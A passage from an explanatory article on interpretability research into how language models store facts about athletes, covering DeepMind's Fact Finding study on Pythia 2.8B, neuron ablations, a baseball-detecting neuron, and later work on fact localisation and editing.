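where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. In the version they tested, each neuron does this for several athletes and adds everything the model knows about them to the residual stream. An athlete's facts are then spread over a group of neurons, but each neuron works directly from the name.

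The other explanation is hash and lookup. A hash function turns each input into an apparently random output, so similar inputs don't get similar outputs. Early MLP layers might do this to names, giving Michael Jordan and Michael Smith representations with almost nothing in common. Neurons in later layers would then connect these representations with facts. There could be one neuron for basketball players and another for people who play for a team in Chicago.

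### Why one neuron can't work from the sum of two names

The reason for the extra hashing step is that a basketball neuron can't work reliably if its input is just the sum of two names. Write u(first) for what a first name contributes to the neuron's input, v(last) for what a surname contributes, and b for the neuron's constant. Suppose the neuron fires when the total is greater than some cut-off c, and that it fires for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Then

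u(Michael) + v(Jordan) + b > c

u(Tim) + v(Duncan) + b > c

Adding the two inequalities gives

u(Michael) + v(Jordan) + u(Tim) + v(Duncan) + 2b > 2c

The same four names can be paired differently without changing the sum:

[u(Michael) + v(Duncan) + b] + [u(Tim) + v(Jordan) + b] > 2c

By the inequality, the two brackets sum to more than 2c, so at least one of them must be greater than c. The neuron therefore also fires for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, even if neither plays basketball.

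For example, suppose Michael and Duncan contribute 2 each, Tim and Jordan contribute 1 each, b = 0, and c = 2.5. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan total 3, so the neuron fires for them. Tim Jordan totals 2 and doesn't activate it, but Michael Duncan totals 4 and activates it more strongly than either real player.

Changing the weights can alter which wrong name activates the neuron, but it can't prevent the error. The proof ignores the rescaling γ that the model applies before each MLP layer. If γ scaled the four sums by different amounts, this could sometimes prevent the error, but not reliably for thousands of names.

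The problem disappears if earlier neurons have combined the names. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan each have a direction in the residual stream, a basketball neuron can have positive weights on both directions and zero weight on those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The neuron may then be an excellent single-neuron probe, but it depends on the earlier weights that combined each player's names.

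### Testing the two explanations

The Google DeepMind team tested several predictions of each explanation:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step detokenization | MLP layers 2 to 6 work independently of one another | Cutting connections between them clearly reduced performance, especially connections from layer 2 |
| Single-step detokenization | the same neurons matter for every fact about a person | For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons' effects were almost uncorrelated |
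| Single-step detokenization | neurons that directly affect the answer combine the names themselves | Earlier layers had already done much of the combining |
| Hash and lookup | sport is unreadable in the early layers and then suddenly becomes readable | Readability rose fairly smoothly, with a larger rise between layers 4 and 5 |
| Hash and lookup | early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger MLP outputs |
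| Hash and lookup | early layers stop treating a name as the sum of its parts | MLP outputs were about 60–70% of the way to losing this structure completely |

To measure how much a neuron combines names, the researchers compared its average activation on four groups:

excess = E(Michael, Jordan) − E(other, Jordan) − E(Michael, other) + E(other, other)

A neuron that adds 1 for each matching name has an excess of 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A neuron that fires only on the full name has an excess of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The researchers then measured how much of the excess came from the neuron's own nonlinearity rather than from its input. The median share from the nonlinearity was about 23%, far below what single-step detokenization predicts. They consider this strong evidence against single-step detokenization but are wary of relying on such a complicated measurement.

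The test on Michael Jordan covered facts such as his sport, team, draft year and shirt number. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over all the athletes and recorded how the probability of each correct answer changed. A neuron that mattered for his sport generally didn't matter for his team or shirt number. The only moderate correlation was between the effects on his NBA draft year and on the year he played at the Olympics, possibly because both answers are years.

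The researchers concluded that single-step detokenization is clearly false, at least in its simple form. The strict version of hash and lookup is also false, because with pure hashing the sport would be undetectable until the lookup began. A mixed version, in which early layers break up the names but also add some information about sport, fits the results better but makes few predictions that could prove it wrong.

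One experiment shows how hard it is to test whether a neuron uses information unique to each athlete. Researchers removed from each athlete's representation the part that lay in the space spanned by the other athletes' representations. A neuron for baseball players could still identify them with an AUROC of about 0.60, so it seemed to use information unique to each athlete. The researchers later realised that the procedure might not have removed everything the baseball players share. If each player's representation is a common "baseball" direction plus random noise, the space spanned by the others may capture that direction only partly.

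The Google DeepMind researchers think they mostly failed at their main goal, which was to explain fully how the neurons look up facts. A neat explanation may not exist. A later part of their series discusses how memorising facts differs from other learning problems in ways that limit the explanations possible. For example, knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help much in working out another athlete's sport. There is therefore little reason to expect training to produce the tidy intermediate steps that a general rule would require.

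The study gives more direct evidence of distributed storage than a weak probe could. When the model knows an athlete's sport, it looks the sport up using several MLP layers that depend on one another, and different facts about the same person depend on different neurons. However, the study covers only three sports in one model from 2023, and athletes' sports may be stored differently from broader categories such as "politician".

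### What newer models add

Ferrando and colleagues found a similar process in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Early attention heads bring the parts of a name together at its last token, and later heads extract the requested attribute. The pattern held for films, songs and cities as well as players, so the broad outline isn't limited to Pythia or to sport. But they didn't trace the lookup through individual MLP neurons, the part that the Google DeepMind team couldn't fully explain.

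The 2026 results on Obama and other entities are harder to reconcile with *Fact Finding*. Yona and colleagues found that suppressing one early-layer neuron in Qwen2.5-7B can impair recall of many facts about one person. Single-step detokenization predicts a similar effect, but that prediction failed for Michael Jordan in Pythia.

The models may differ, since the effects of such neurons were much weaker in most of the other models that Yona and colleagues tested. The interventions differed too. The Google DeepMind researchers set each neuron to its average over athletes, a much smaller change than multiplying its activation by −3. The larger change could disrupt the model's recognition of Obama even if it normally relies on many neurons to identify him. Repeating the nine-fact test on Qwen2.5-7B with the milder intervention would help show which explanation is right.

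Liu and colleagues' 2025 ablations on Llama 2 are also evidence for distributed storage, but the evidence is weak because the ablated neurons respond to the question, not the answer.

### What a strong probe shows

A weak probe doesn't prove that storage is distributed. The Google DeepMind team found a neuron in the same layers of Pythia 2.8B that is a good test of whether a strong probe proves that storage is local. Neuron 6,045 in layer 5 is more active on baseball players than on other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.893. It also makes the model more likely to answer "baseball" and less likely to answer "football", partly through the attention head in layer 16.

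Ablation shows how much the model relies on it:

| Baseball neuron | Loss on baseball players | Equivalent probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0.167 | 0.85 |
| set to its average | 0.284 | 0.75 |
| set to zero | 0.559 | 0.57 |

The last column converts each loss into a typical probability, e^−loss. Setting the neuron to its average removes its information about a particular player while keeping its usual output, so the middle row better measures the effect of losing that information. The loss rises by 70%, a large effect for a single neuron. But the model still gives the correct answer a typical probability of about 0.75, so most of what it needs to identify baseball players must be elsewhere.

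The neuron seems to partly amplify information that earlier layers have already extracted. Its input weights and output vector point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.456 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). It therefore responds to some of the same "baseball" signal that it adds.

However, the neuron does more than amplify. Its AUROC fell only from 0.887 to 0.83 after the researchers removed the parts of its input weights that point along its output vector and along two directions that promote "baseball" in the answer. The neuron therefore uses other information about the players, and it may do part of the lookup itself.

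The neuron probably responds to more than baseball. In news articles, it was active in text about baseball and sometimes other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of the post suggested that "goal" might be a sign that the text isn't about American football, which would fit the neuron's tendency to make "football" less likely. The researchers didn't investigate this in detail.

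The same layers can therefore contain both a single neuron that makes a strong probe and a widely distributed lookup. If Gurnee and colleagues had found an equally good neuron for "politician", that wouldn't have shown that the neuron stores who the politicians are, nor would finding only poor ones have shown that information about politicians is more distributed than information about baseball.

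### Editing a fact and finding it

Facts are stored in a model's weights, but intervening on its activations can help locate them. In *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models*, Meng used such interventions to find the parts of a model that are decisive for a factual prediction, and concluded that factual recall corresponds to a sparse, localisable computation in the weights of MLP layers. This need not conflict with *Fact Finding*, since a computation can be confined to certain layers and still involve thousands of neurons.

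However, a successful edit doesn't show that the edited weights originally held the fact. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a page of course material, describes experiments suggesting that researchers can change a fact by editing weights outside the place where causal tracing locates it. Causal tracing restores a disrupted model's activations piece by piece to see which ones bring back the correct answer. It therefore identifies activations that matter for recall, but edits elsewhere may also work.

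In the hypothetical Merkel model, for example, one could make the model call her a singer by changing the output vector of the early Merkel neuron, which holds the fact. One could also leave that neuron unchanged and add a neuron in a later layer that activates for Merkel, cancels "politician" and adds "singer". Both edits would produce the same answer, but the second would leave the original fact in place.
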